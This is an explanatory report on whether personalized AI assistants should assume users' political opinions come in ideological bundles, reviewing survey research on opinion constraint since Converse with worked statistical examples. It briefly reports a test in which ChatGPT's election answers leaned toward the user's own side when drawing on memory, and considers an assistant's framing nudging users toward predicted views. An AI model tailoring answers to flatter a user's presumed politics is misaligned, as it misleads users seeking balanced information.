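# Should personalized AI assume that individual preferences come in coherent ideological bundles?

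## What it means to assume that opinions come in bundles

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude adapt their answers to the person using them. On political subjects, they usually have only a few scattered remarks to work from. To adapt an answer on an issue the user has never raised, an assistant has to guess what she thinks. It can base that guess on her other opinions, because parties and ideologies bundle positions on different issues. An American who hears that a neighbor opposes gun control may well assume that the neighbor also wants lower taxes and a smaller government. An assistant can make the same kind of assumption about millions of users at once, without telling them.

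Suppose a user mentions to her assistant that she opposes stricter gun laws. Weeks later, she asks it to help her weigh a ballot measure on public childcare. She has never mentioned a political party or taxes. Should her remark about guns affect what the assistant tells her about childcare?

Requests like hers are fairly common. In late September 2026, 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Surveys put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information anywhere from 8% to 40%, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's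 Center for Information Technology Policy. The center also ran a test on the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users and found that answers to election questions leaned slightly toward the user's side when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of them.

### Opinions, ideologies and constraint

In this report, an opinion is a position on a single issue, such as being for or against stricter gun laws. An ideology is a system of ideas that connects many such positions and offers reasons for holding them together. A bundle is the set of positions on different issues that a party or ideology presents as belonging together. The bundle assumption is that a person who holds some of the positions in a bundle also holds the others.

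The usual way of testing that assumption goes back to the American political scientist Philip Converse. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) called whatever ties a person's ideas and attitudes together "constraint", and defined it as "the success we would have in predicting" someone's further attitudes from one that we already know. A person who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension system, is probably a conservative, he wrote, and so probably also opposes nationalizing private industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes. This reasoning infers a label from one opinion, then infers other opinions from the label. An assistant that predicts a user's views on childcare from their views on guns may well reason the same way. But Converse stressed that constraint is a matter of degree.

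Converse also thought that logic accounts for little of this constraint. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, but few political positions exclude one another so clearly. He gave the example of the Shakers, a celibate religious community that dressed plainly and kept apart from the world. They prized new technology and built a prototype of the washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish would expect them to dislike such things. Converse traced most constraint to social sources. People in similar circumstances come to hold similar combinations of views, and a small number of thinkers and politicians combine ideas into wholes, which then spread in "packages" along with the knowledge of "what goes with what".

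Views on gun laws and childcare have no logical connection. If the user in the example opposes both, she may have learned from a party that the two positions go together, or a broader attitude, such as distrust of government, may lead her to both. If neither is true of her, the guess has no basis. Converse warned in particular against assuming that followers' opinions show the same constraint as their leaders'. A legislator known for cutting taxes will probably oppose new welfare spending, but a voter who backed him for the tax cuts may not.

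Some opinions don't belong to any bundle. *The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) gives the example of a voter who is fiscally conservative but favors generous unemployment benefits, perhaps because he was once out of work. This is an idiosyncratic preference, a stable opinion that nobody could predict from the person's other opinions. It can be as firm and well reasoned as any position in a party platform.

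### Measuring the tie between two opinions

Four statistical ideas come up whenever researchers try to say how strong constraint is, and small invented numbers are enough to explain them.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of answers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Suppose that 50 of 100 people oppose stricter gun laws and the other 50 support them, and that 35 of the opponents and 15 of the supporters oppose public childcare. Because both questions split the group evenly, the correlation is the share of gun-law opponents who oppose childcare (70%) minus the share of gun-law supporters who do (30%), or 0.4.

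Share of variance expresses the same relation as a fraction of the differences between people. Half of this group opposes public childcare and half does not, which gives a variance of 0.25 (0.5 times 0.5), the highest possible for a two-way split. Among the gun-law opponents alone, the split is 70 to 30, which gives a variance of 0.21, and the variance is the same among the supporters. Knowing people's views on guns therefore reduces the variance by 0.04, or 16%, which is the correlation squared, and leaves the other 84% unexplained. The ideology share is the part of the variation in answers to a question that is explained by people's places on a common left-right dimension, instead of by a single opinion.

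The baseline is the accuracy a forecaster gets by predicting the most common answer for everyone. In a June 2025 AP-NORC poll, reported by The Hill, 64% of US adults favored free or low-cost day care for children too young for public school, 15% opposed it and 20% took neither side. Guessing "in favor" for every US adult would therefore be right 64% of the time. An assistant with the same success rate has learned nothing about its users beyond what the published poll results show.

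A high baseline can hide a real correlation. In the table below, 64 of 100 people are in favor, as in the poll, but the split by views on guns is made up.

| | Favor public childcare | Do not favor it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose stricter gun laws | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Support stricter gun laws | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The two opinions are correlated here, at about 0.21, but most opponents of gun laws still favor public childcare, so that remains the best guess about any one of them. A forecaster who predicts that every opponent of gun laws rejects public childcare and every supporter favors it gets 60 people right (23 plus 37). A forecaster who ignores guns and predicts that everyone favors public childcare does better, with 64 right.

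Hold-out accuracy is the share of answers a model predicts correctly when those answers were hidden from it during fitting. If ten people answer ten questions each, a researcher can hide ten of the 100 answers, fit a model to the other 90 and count how many of the hidden ones it predicts correctly. Seven out of ten is a hold-out accuracy of 70%. If the baseline gets six, knowing people's other opinions has added one correct answer in ten. Marble and Tyler do this with real surveys and votes, hiding a random tenth of the answers at a time. Hiding answers matters because a flexible model can fit accidental patterns in the answers it has seen, and those patterns fail on new ones. Hold-out accuracy also suits the assistant's situation, since the assistant has to predict the user's view on childcare without having seen it.

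### How an assistant comes to know about a user

The assistant has access to everything the user has typed in the current conversation. In the example, that is only her request for help with the ballot measure, so the assistant must get the remark about guns from somewhere else.

A user's political label might come from her custom instructions, the standing notes in which she states what the assistant should know about her and how it should respond. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes these from memory, which develops across conversations and can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. A user who writes "I'm a libertarian" in her instructions has at least chosen the label herself.

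Users seldom choose what an assistant stores in memory about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. Whether an assistant saves a passing remark about guns also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not save politics to memory unless the user turns this on. Users on paid plans can still have Claude search their old chats. A user profile is what an assistant has stored or inferred about a user and brings to later conversations.

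Much of what a profile does is uncontroversial. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes the company's 2026 memory system, gives the example of a vegetarian who asks for meal suggestions and gets vegetarian ones. In that case, the system uses a preference about food to answer a question about food. Using a person's view on guns to answer a question about childcare also requires assuming that their opinions on the two subjects belong to one bundle.

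### Three versions of the assumption

People who object to the bundle assumption and people who defend it often have different claims in mind.

In the strong version of this assumption, the assistant infers the user's remaining opinions from a label. It labels her "conservative" and treats her opposition to the childcare measure as known. Even a correct label would be weak support for that conclusion. Gomez Licon and Sanders (2025) reported in *Majority of U.S. adults say child care costs are 'major problem'* that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to back free or low-cost day care in the 2025 poll, but that the idea was popular across the board. A specific measure with a stated cost could divide voters more sharply than the general idea did; only about half of the adults in the same poll wanted the federal government to make helping families with childcare costs a high priority.

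In the graded version, an assistant uses a person's known opinions to adjust its estimates of their other opinions by a measured amount. With the invented table above, the remark about guns would lower the probability that the user favors public childcare from 64% to 54%. The assistant would be less sure that she supports it but would not conclude that she opposes it. To make this adjustment, it needs a measurement of how the two issues are related among people who resemble the user, not just an impression that gun owners and fiscal conservatives are the same people.

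The issue-by-issue version ignores the remark about guns. The assistant starts from the baseline, or from no guess, and considers only facts that bear directly on childcare, such as whether the user has small children or who she thinks should pay. Gomez Licon and Sanders spoke to a Texas grandmother who helps look after her one-year-old grandson, once ran a day care from her home, and finds today's fees surprisingly high. She wondered about a cap on costs but did not think the government should pay. Details like these are better evidence of how someone might approach a childcare measure than her views on firearms would be.

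The other two versions are extreme cases of the graded one. If constraint were nearly perfect, the measured shift would be so large that a label would be enough to infer a person's opinions. If constraint were close to zero, the shift would vanish and each issue would have to be treated separately. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong constraint is, which surveys can estimate and which may differ from one pair of issues to another.

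### How the assumption gets into a system

The assumption enters a personalized AI most visibly through a label. A person or an automatic process writes "user is conservative" into a profile, and the AI uses it in later answers. A user who can see the label can correct or delete it.

Correlations learned from text are harder to spot. Language models learn from their training text which statements tend to appear together. If writers who argue against gun laws often argue against public spending too, a mention of guns can make arguments against spending more likely in a later answer, even though no one wrote down a label for the user to delete. ChatGPT can list the sources of personal context behind a response, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

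The design of a preference model can also introduce the assumption. Developers often train a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score how much they would prefer a given response. If the designer sorts users into a few groups and gives each group its own scores, a single opinion may be enough to place a user in a group, and the system then infers all her other preferences from that group. This can happen even if the designer wasn't thinking about politics. Pluralistic alignment methods, which aim to make AI serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set, vary in how much they build in this kind of grouping.

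### What is true and what an assistant may do

Surveys can show whether opinions go together in a given population at a given time, but a correlation alone cannot settle whether an assistant may act on it. Even if nine in ten opponents of stricter gun laws also opposed public childcare, the user in the example would still have asked for help weighing a measure, which calls for considerations on both sides. An answer that played down the case in favor because she would probably reject it would fail her even if the guess was right. One could even argue that a confident guess is a reason to lean the other way and give her the arguments she is least likely to have met.

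The stakes also depend on how the assistant uses the guess. Using it to decide which of two fair summaries comes first matters less than using it to decide which facts to leave out. The request may also make guessing unnecessary. If she had asked for a letter to the local paper opposing the measure, the assistant would know which side to argue without considering anything she once said about guns.

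## Whether people's opinions hang together: the survey debate since 1964

Political scientists have argued for sixty years about how much constraint ordinary people's opinions show. Converse opened the debate with his definition of constraint. He compared politicians with voters in the 1950s and found that a voter's opinion on one issue did little to predict her opinion on another. His critics replied that voters had real and fairly stable opinions, which badly written survey questions had obscured. Both sides relied mostly on American surveys.

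### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse used two samples from 1958, one of candidates for the US Congress and one a cross-section of the national electorate. Both groups answered similar questions on four domestic issues (jobs, aid to education, housing, and fair treatment of Black Americans) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments abroad, and isolationism). For each pair of issues, he calculated a coefficient that, like a correlation, runs from −1 to 1. It uses only the order of the answers, so its values are not directly comparable with ordinary correlations.

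| Average coefficient | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The pairs of issues behind these averages differed widely. Views on government help with jobs and on federal housing policy were strongly related among candidates (0.59) but almost unrelated among the public (0.08). Views on jobs and aid to education were fairly closely related even among the public (0.45, against 0.62 for the candidates).

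Opinions that went together among the candidates were sometimes linked in the opposite direction among the public. Candidates who favored federal aid to education also tended to favor an active role for the United States abroad, while members of the public who supported education aid leaned slightly toward isolationism. Using the candidates' pattern to predict voters' views on these issues would have been less accurate than assuming no connection.

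Voters' answers on school desegregation and on fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing were more closely related than candidates' answers, the reverse of the usual pattern. The voters' coefficient was 0.57, the highest for any pair of questions in the public sample. The candidates' was only 0.31, though their desegregation question also mentioned federal aid to schools, which some of them opposed on principle. Converse argued that most voters organize their opinions around visible groups, not abstract ideas such as the proper role of the federal government. Many people will therefore connect two policies that plainly help or hurt the same group, but gun laws and public childcare have no obvious group in common.

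### What people meant by their labels

Weak coefficients might only show that voters organize their opinions in a way that a list of policy questions misses. Converse therefore also looked at 1956 interviews in which people talked about the parties and candidates in their own words. Only 2.5% of them judged politics by an abstract yardstick such as the liberal-conservative scale. Another 9% mentioned one but made little use of it or seemed unsure what it meant. The largest group, 42%, talked about what a party would do for farmers, workers, big business or another group. A further 24% credited or blamed a party for the state of the country, or cared about a single narrow policy, and 22.5% mentioned no policy.

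One man in the sample called himself a strong Socialist. He was a working man and knew that Socialists stood for the working man against the rich. But when the interviewer asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he felt strongly that it should. His other answers had no connection with socialist doctrine either. An assistant that read "socialist" in his custom instructions and inferred his other views from it would have got them badly wrong, even though he had sincerely chosen the label himself.

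Respondents had similar trouble with the words "liberal" and "conservative". When researchers reinterviewed them in 1960, 37% could give no meaning for the distinction, and only 17% gave one that Converse considered broad. Nearly half of the best answers were about whether a party spent or saved money. One respondent thought the Republicans were more conservative because they were "more saving with money and our natural resources". About one adult in ten had finished college at the time, so Converse's percentages may not hold today. But that respondent's use of "conservative" is still reasonable, and an assistant cannot tell from the word alone whether a user means it that way.

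### Answers that changed between interviews

A coefficient for a whole population cannot distinguish people who have no opinions from people who have firm opinions in unusual combinations, because both groups weaken it. Converse anticipated this objection and thought he could test it. If voters had private belief systems that made sense to them, they should at least give the same answers when interviewed again.

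Over four years, interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their position, though he inferred this from their voting records rather than from repeated interviews. Voters' party loyalty was far more stable than their position on any issue.

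Converse also found that people's answers from four years earlier predicted their current answers as well as their answers from two years earlier did. If people changed their minds gradually, the more recent answers should have predicted better. He concluded that only one plausible mixture of people could produce this pattern, in which some have a fixed opinion and repeat it at every interview, and everyone else answers as though flipping a coin. In that mixture, the time between interviews makes no difference, because the fixed opinions never change and the random answers are unrelated to earlier ones.

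Converse called this the "black and white" model. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits the public evenly, and 6 people in 20 have a fixed opinion while the other 14 answer as if flipping a coin each time. All 6 give the same answer twice, and 7 of the 14 do so by chance. In total, 13 in 20 repeat their answer, which is the figure Converse found, although fewer than a third of these people have an opinion.

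The model fitted answers to one question almost perfectly, whether to leave power and housing to private business. Converse had picked this question for the test because it seemed the most likely to fit, since it was the most ideological in the set and had the least stable answers. He estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

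Converse thought that different people cared about and had real opinions on different issues, and he called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public". Among people who belonged to the issue publics for both questions in a pair, the coefficients were closer to the candidates' than to the general public's. A user who brings up gun laws unprompted probably has a real opinion about them, but the assistant has no such evidence that she has one about childcare.

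### The measurement-error reply

Christopher Achen offered a different explanation of the same instability in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He attributed much of it to the questions. A vague question can make a stable opinion look unstable if a person reads it differently from one interview to the next. The question about private business, for example, mentions electric power and housing together and names no actual policy. Someone who wants public power plants and private homebuilders could sensibly answer either way.

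Achen treats each answer as a person's real position plus some random error. Suppose that everyone in the yes-or-no example has a fixed opinion, but each answer has a 23% chance of being wrong. Two answers match if both are right (0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.59) or both are wrong (0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.05). The total is about 65%, or 13 in 20 again. Old answers also predict as well as recent ones, because the errors at one interview are independent of the errors at another.

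In this simplified case, even three interviews cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Both imply that a little under half the public will give the same answer in all three, although 70% of people have no opinion in Converse's version and everyone has one in Achen's.

Converse had anticipated part of this objection. He found that people who had shown particular concern with an issue elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it, almost as stable as party loyalty. Since everyone was asked the same question, this is good evidence that instability depends on the person as well as on the wording. It does not prove that the other respondents had no opinions, because people who follow an issue may also find it easier to work out what a vague question means.

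Random error also weakens the measured correlation between issues. In the earlier invented example, views on guns and childcare had a correlation of 0.4. If each answer has a 23% chance of being wrong, a survey will show a correlation of only about 0.12. A researcher who treated that figure as the true correlation would badly underestimate constraint.

In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder proposed reducing random error by averaging each person's answers to many questions in the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average. For the same reason, a student's total on twenty exam questions measures what she knows better than her answer to one does. Ansolabehere and his colleagues found that the averages became steadily more stable as they added questions, and could approach the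 stability of party loyalty.

A standard formula shows why. If answers to a single question correlate at *r* from one interview to the next, and every question in an area measures the same underlying attitude with independent errors, then the average of *k* questions correlates at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) between interviews. The table below uses *r* = 0.3, which matches the 13-in-20 example. It also shows the correlation a survey would find between two areas if the true correlation is 0.4 and if it is 0.1.

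| Questions averaged per area | Stability over time | Observed correlation between areas (true value 0.4) | Observed correlation between areas (true value 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Stability rises toward 1 in both cases. The correlation between areas also rises, but only to its true value, which can be low. A survey with long batteries of questions could therefore find that people have very stable attitudes to both economic policy and moral issues, but that one barely predicts the other. Evidence of stable opinions rebuts the claim that voters have none, but the bundle assumption holds only if the correlation between areas is also high.

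In recent data, people's opinions on the same subject correlate more strongly than their opinions on different subjects. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, asked four questions on each of four subjects: transport funding, a flat tax, health care for veterans, and the financial industry. In a sample of about 3,000 people from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the average correlation was about 0.3 between questions on the same subject and 0.06 between questions on different subjects. In a second online sample, the figures were 0.12 and zero. Correcting for measurement error would raise the positive correlations, as Coppock and Green point out, but it would not change a correlation of exactly zero, and the contrast between same-subject and different-subject pairs would remain. These were not random samples of Americans, so the contrast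 is more informative than the exact numbers.

Averaging has another drawback for personalization, because it treats everything particular to one question as error. A fiscal conservative who favors generous unemployment benefits will come out as a conservative on economic policy, a little closer to the center than he would otherwise be. His opinion on benefits can't be seen in the average, however firmly he holds it. This matters little to a researcher who wants to explain how people vote for president, but an assistant helping someone think about one childcare measure needs that kind of specific opinion.

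### Three accounts of the voter

Achen's reply also reopened the possibility that people hold stable but unusual combinations of opinions. Converse had rejected it because people's answers kept changing, but that reason fails if a good part of the change is error. In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book based on repeated interviews with the same people in Britain, Nick Vivyan, Benjamin Lauderdale and Chris Hanretty describe the resulting disagreement as one between three accounts of the voter.

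According to the "ideological voter" account, a few dimensions, perhaps just a left-right scale, organize people's opinions on many policies. If this is right, a user's remark about guns is evidence of where she stands on the scale, and her position on the scale is evidence of what she thinks about childcare. A designer can rely on the bundle assumption only if something like this account is true.

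The "innocent voter" account, which continues Converse's argument, holds that most people have no meaningful opinion on most issues and give unstable, disorganized answers unless they are repeating their party's line. Donald Kinder and Nathan Kalmoe defended this view of Americans in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* (2017). *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup, 2022) cites Kinder and Kalmoe's figures, in which about three-quarters of Americans identify as liberal or conservative, and later work by Kalmoe, in which only 20% to 30% appeared to organize their beliefs ideologically. If both figures are about right, most Americans who would tell an assistant they are liberal or conservative do not have the set of opinions that goes with the label. On this account, a user may also have no opinion for the assistant to guess. Someone who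 has never thought about public childcare has no hidden view of it, and might form one while reading the assistant's answer.

According to the "idiosyncratic voter" account, people have real opinions, but each person has them on a different set of issues and often in combinations that no party offers. If so, a user may know exactly what she thinks about childcare, but her views on guns would be little help in predicting her view on childcare.

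Vivyan and colleagues found that each account explains part of what British voters think and do. They argue that idiosyncratic opinions are nonetheless widespread and have a significant effect on how people vote. This effect suggests that the opinions are more than random answers that happened to repeat, since random answers would not influence anyone's vote. In an earlier American study, *Decomposing public opinion variation into ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability* (2018), the same three researchers estimated that ideology accounts for only about one-seventh of the variation in opinions.

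Other researchers give ideology a larger role. Many Americans express a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Moderates* that most of these people are genuine centrists. Their method tries to distinguish centrists from inattentive respondents and from people whom a single liberal-conservative scale describes badly. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) objected, in a critique also titled *Moderates*, that the method counts voters as ideological unless they answer at random or all share one distinctive set of views. People whose views are unusual in many different ways share no such set, so the method can mistake them for centrists. In Broockman and Lauderdale's simulations, this error was large.

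The dispute matters for the design of AI assistants. A centrist might favor a modest childcare program and modest gun laws. Someone who wants free childcare for every family and no gun laws could get the same score on a left-right scale, because her two positions cancel out. An assistant that treated her as a moderate would misjudge her views on both issues.

### Knowing the norm and following it

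Researchers since Converse have usually assumed that people with inconsistent opinions do not know what their side is supposed to believe. Groenendyk and colleagues tested this by measuring that knowledge separately from people's opinions. They surveyed 497 American liberals and 464 conservatives about 16 issues. For each issue, participants gave their own opinion and estimated how strongly other members of their ideological group would approve or disapprove of their voting for a candidate who held a given position.

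About half of the participants could earn a $2 bonus if their estimate on one randomly chosen issue matched the most common estimate in their group. Economists call this a coordination game. A conservative who wants the bonus does best to report the estimate she expects other conservatives to give, rather than her own opinion or what she thinks conservatives should believe. The researchers counted a position as a norm if more than half of the group agreed on whether it would meet with approval or disapproval.

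Most issues had a clear norm, but conservatives did not agree on whether other conservatives would approve of more spending on childcare, and they were equally divided on health care. So even if the user in the running example is a conservative who follows every conservative norm, an assistant cannot work out her opinion of the childcare measure from her label. On education and fighting crime, liberals and conservatives each expected their own side to approve of more spending. An assistant that assumes the two camps always want opposite things would be wrong on those issues.

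Groenendyk and colleagues found that people knew their group's norms better than they followed them. A single liberal-conservative dimension explained 52% of the variation in what participants thought their group expected, but only 37% in their own opinions. Almost everyone departed from their group's norm on at least one issue. The researchers called a departure "pragmatic" if the person knew the norm and "innocent" if they did not. At least one pragmatic departure was made by 63% of liberals and 73% of conservatives.

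These findings count against the idea that inconsistency is mostly ignorance, but they do not rule it out. Fewer than four in ten of the average participant's departures were pragmatic, so in most cases the participant was still unaware of the norm. Calling this ignorance can mislead, though, since a person who misjudges what other conservatives think about sentencing may have a firm opinion of her own. The survey's main analysis also excluded people who placed themselves in the middle of the ideological scale or nowhere on it, about a quarter of the full sample.

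The researchers then tested whether norms affect the opinions themselves. Without giving participants any new information, they varied the order of the questions so that some thought about their group's expectations before giving their own views. Those participants gave opinions closer to the norms, by 0.22 points among conservatives and 0.28 among liberals on a scale from 0 to 10. The shift is small in absolute terms but amounts to roughly a quarter of the usual spread between participants. Among people without an ideological identity, the order made no significant difference.

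In a follow-up with concrete policies on immigration and gay rights, the reminder had a stronger effect. It made participants less likely to express an opinion that went against what they believed was their group's norm, although the result for conservatives on gay rights was statistically uncertain. If reminders work the same way in conversation, an assistant that begins "as a conservative, you may feel" could push a user toward the opinion it had predicted for her, and her agreement would then seem to confirm the prediction.

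### Changing one opinion

Two opinions can be correlated even though neither depends on the other. The constraint discussed so far is usually called static. Converse also described dynamic constraint, in which a change in one opinion causes a change in another. Coppock and Green looked for it by changing people's minds about one issue and checking whether their other opinions changed too.

In their main experiment, participants read one of four newspaper opinion pieces, or none, and then answered questions on all four subjects. The pieces attacked subsidies for the passenger railroad Amtrak, called for a flat tax, criticized the government's health care for veterans, and defended Wall Street against regulation. Each took a libertarian position and complained about government waste or meddling. Someone who reasons from principles might have become more doubtful about government spending on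 railroads after reading about the failures of veterans' health care.

Participants changed their minds about the subject of the article they had read, and much of the change remained a month later. Their views on the other three subjects did not change. Across all the samples, the average effect on those subjects was 1.4% of the effect on the article's subject. The margin of error ran from −8% to 6%, so even a modest spillover would probably have shown up.

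The researchers also ran the experiment on 2,181 congressional staffers, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Their opinions on different subjects had an average correlation of 0.22, much higher than in the two samples of the public. But when an article changed their minds about one subject, they did not adjust their views on the others either.

The same result held for more closely related issues. In another experiment, some participants were asked whether employers should be able to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and others were asked the same question about employers with deeply held religious convictions. Mentioning religion raised support for the employers by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. It had no clear effect on answers about school prayer, same-sex marriage, or local officials with religious objections to issuing marriage licenses. Yet answers to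 all these questions were substantially correlated, at 0.3 to 0.7, so knowing a person's view on one would have helped to predict the others.

When an assistant that keeps a user profile first learns that a user opposes gun laws, a measured correlation could justify a small adjustment to its estimate of her other views. But if she later reads about a shooting and comes to support stricter laws, Coppock and Green's results suggest that her views on taxes and childcare probably won't change. A system that stores one ideological score for each user, and adjusts it whenever she changes her mind about anything, would revise all its other guesses for no good reason.

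The experiments have limits. An article in an online survey is a weak influence compared with years of family, work and political news, and the people it persuades may be those whose opinions were least connected to begin with. Coppock and Green acknowledge the second problem and call for more research on it. They also cite an exception in which canvassers talked with voters at their doors about transgender rights, and the voters' opinions on gay rights changed as well.

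If people do not work out one opinion from another, the elite participants must have acquired their matching opinions in some other way. A final experiment by Coppock and Green suggests one possibility. They selected people who had said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services but also more federal spending on education. They pointed out the contradiction to half of these people, then asked all of them about five other areas of spending, including Social Security and defense. Those who had heard about the contradiction wanted less spending than the other half, by about 0.17 points in one sample and 0.15 in another, on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to 1 (increase everything). Coppock and Green suspect that party leaders, interest groups and commentators point out such contradictions to politicians every day, and that this keeps elite opinions consistent, but they did not measure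 how often it happens. Most voters seldom have anyone check whether their opinions on different issues fit together.

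## How well known opinions predict unknown ones

If an assistant infers an ordinary American's left-right position from her views on guns and a few other subjects, that position will help only a little in predicting her opinion on another issue, such as public childcare. A politician's left-right position helps a great deal. Political scientists find this difference both when they estimate how much of the variation in people's answers a common left-right dimension explains and when they hide some answers and count how many a model predicts correctly from the rest.

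### Three parts of an answer

Lauderdale and colleagues treat a survey answer as the sum of three terms:

*answer = (issue weight × ideology) + stable personal deviation + instability*

Ideology is a person's position on one scale that applies to every issue. The researchers fit the scale that best accounts for how opinions go together in the sample, rather than defining left and right in advance. The issue weight is the strength of the link between that scale and an issue. If the weight is close to zero, knowing a person's ideology is no help in guessing her opinion on the issue.

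A stable personal deviation, or idiosyncratic preference, is the gap between a person's lasting view on an issue and the view her ideology would predict. A fiscal conservative who favors generous unemployment benefits has a large deviation on that issue. Each person has a separate deviation for each issue, and the model assumes that knowing one does not help predict another.

Instability covers whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again, including any real change of mind.

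The model treats the three terms as independent, so their variances add up to the total variance. If ideology is scaled to a variance of 1, the ideology share is *b*² / (*b*² + *d*² + *e*²), where *b* is the issue weight, *d*² is the variance of the deviations and *e*² is the variance of the instability.

Estimating all three shares requires more than one interview per person, because a stable deviation and a careless click look the same in a single interview. For *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) surveyed 1,137 Americans in early January 2014 and 513 of them again in late February. Lauderdale and colleagues used the answers to his questions on 13 issues, which offered concrete policies ranging from far left to far right.

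| Source of variation | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 14% | 11–17% |
| Idiosyncratic preferences | 42% | 38–45% |
| Instability | 45% | 41–48% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Two correlations that Broockman reported from the same survey give nearly the same shares. Across the two interviews, the average correlation was 0.56 between answers to the same question and 0.13 between answers to different questions. In the model, answers to different questions have only ideology in common, so the ideology share is roughly 0.13. Answers to the same question also have the personal deviation in common, which accounts for the other 0.43 of their correlation. Instability accounts for the 0.44 by which that correlation falls short of 1.

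These correlations are also evidence in the dispute over measurement error. If people had only an ideology and answered every question with a lot of random error, the error would weaken both correlations about equally. The correlation for repeated questions is much higher, so people have lasting views on particular issues that their other opinions do not predict. Only about a quarter of the stable variation is ideological (14 of 56 percentage points).

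Stable opinions were not always ideological. The most ideological issues in the survey were Medicare (public health insurance for older Americans), taxes, Social Security and health care. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but a person's left-right position barely helped predict them. Opinions on labor unions were unstable and hard to predict.

The ideology share also depends on how finely a survey measures opinion. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the answers into three categories (left of current policy, current policy, right of current policy), the ideology share rose from 14% to 20%, and the share due to instability fell by the same amount. Ideology therefore predicts which direction someone wants policy to move better than how far. An assistant can more reliably guess that a user wants less public spending on childcare than how much less.

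The researchers interviewed people only twice, so they could not separate real changes of mind from other instability, though six weeks leaves little time for real changes. The people who took part twice knew somewhat more about politics than those who dropped out, which probably inflates the ideology share slightly. The survey also covered only prominent issues. Lauderdale and colleagues would expect less ideology and more instability on obscure issues, which could easily include a local ballot measure on childcare.

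The method does find strong ideology where it exists. Broockman had asked state legislators many of the same questions. On the issues both groups were asked about, ideology explained 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. The legislators answered only once, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 45% came from idiosyncratic views and how much from unstable answers.

Mongrain and Walgrave (2026) report in *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?* that opinions are about as loosely connected in Belgium. They analyzed more than six million sessions on an online tool that compares users' views with parties' positions. In the most popular version, in Dutch, the average correlation between two policy statements was 0.15, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. The average among party leaders was 0.34, but that comparison is weak because there were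 only seven leaders, and seven people answering at random would produce an average of about a third. The citizens' figure isn't inflated by chance in this way, but it is probably a little too high for the Belgian public, since people who use these tools tend to know more about politics.

### Predicting hidden answers

The ideology share describes variance, but anyone building an assistant needs to know how often its predictions will be right. Marble and Tyler measure hold-out accuracy directly by hiding some answers and predicting them from the rest. For each yes-or-no question, their model estimates how popular "yes" is overall and how strongly the answer depends on a person's left-right position. It estimates that position from the person's remaining answers, then predicts the more likely option for each hidden answer. The baseline predictions come from the same model without the left-right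 positions.

Marble and Tyler ran the test on two 2012 surveys of the American public. The American National Election Studies (ANES) survey had 2,054 respondents and 28 questions. The Cooperative Congressional Election Survey (CCES) asked 54,068 people how they would vote on ten bills, most of which had come before Congress.

| Group | Hold-out accuracy with one dimension | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
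| Public, ANES | 69% | 7 points (from 62%) |
| Public, CCES | 71% | 8 points (from 63%) |
| State legislators | about 83% | more than 20 points |
| US senators, 2005–2007 | nearly 90% | about 20 points |

Most of the 69% or 71% accuracy comes from predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone. In the ANES, this baseline gets 38 answers in 100 wrong, and adding people's left-right positions reduces the errors to 31. Across the two surveys, ideology corrects about 20% of the baseline's errors. For senators and state legislators, Marble and Tyler put the figure at 67%.

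They found that differences in the questions don't fully explain why politicians are more predictable than the public. On the same bills, accuracy was still nearly 90% for senators and 71% for the public. State legislators were also far more predictable than the public in Broockman's survey, which the legislators answered anonymously, so public pressure to vote with the party cannot explain the whole gap either.

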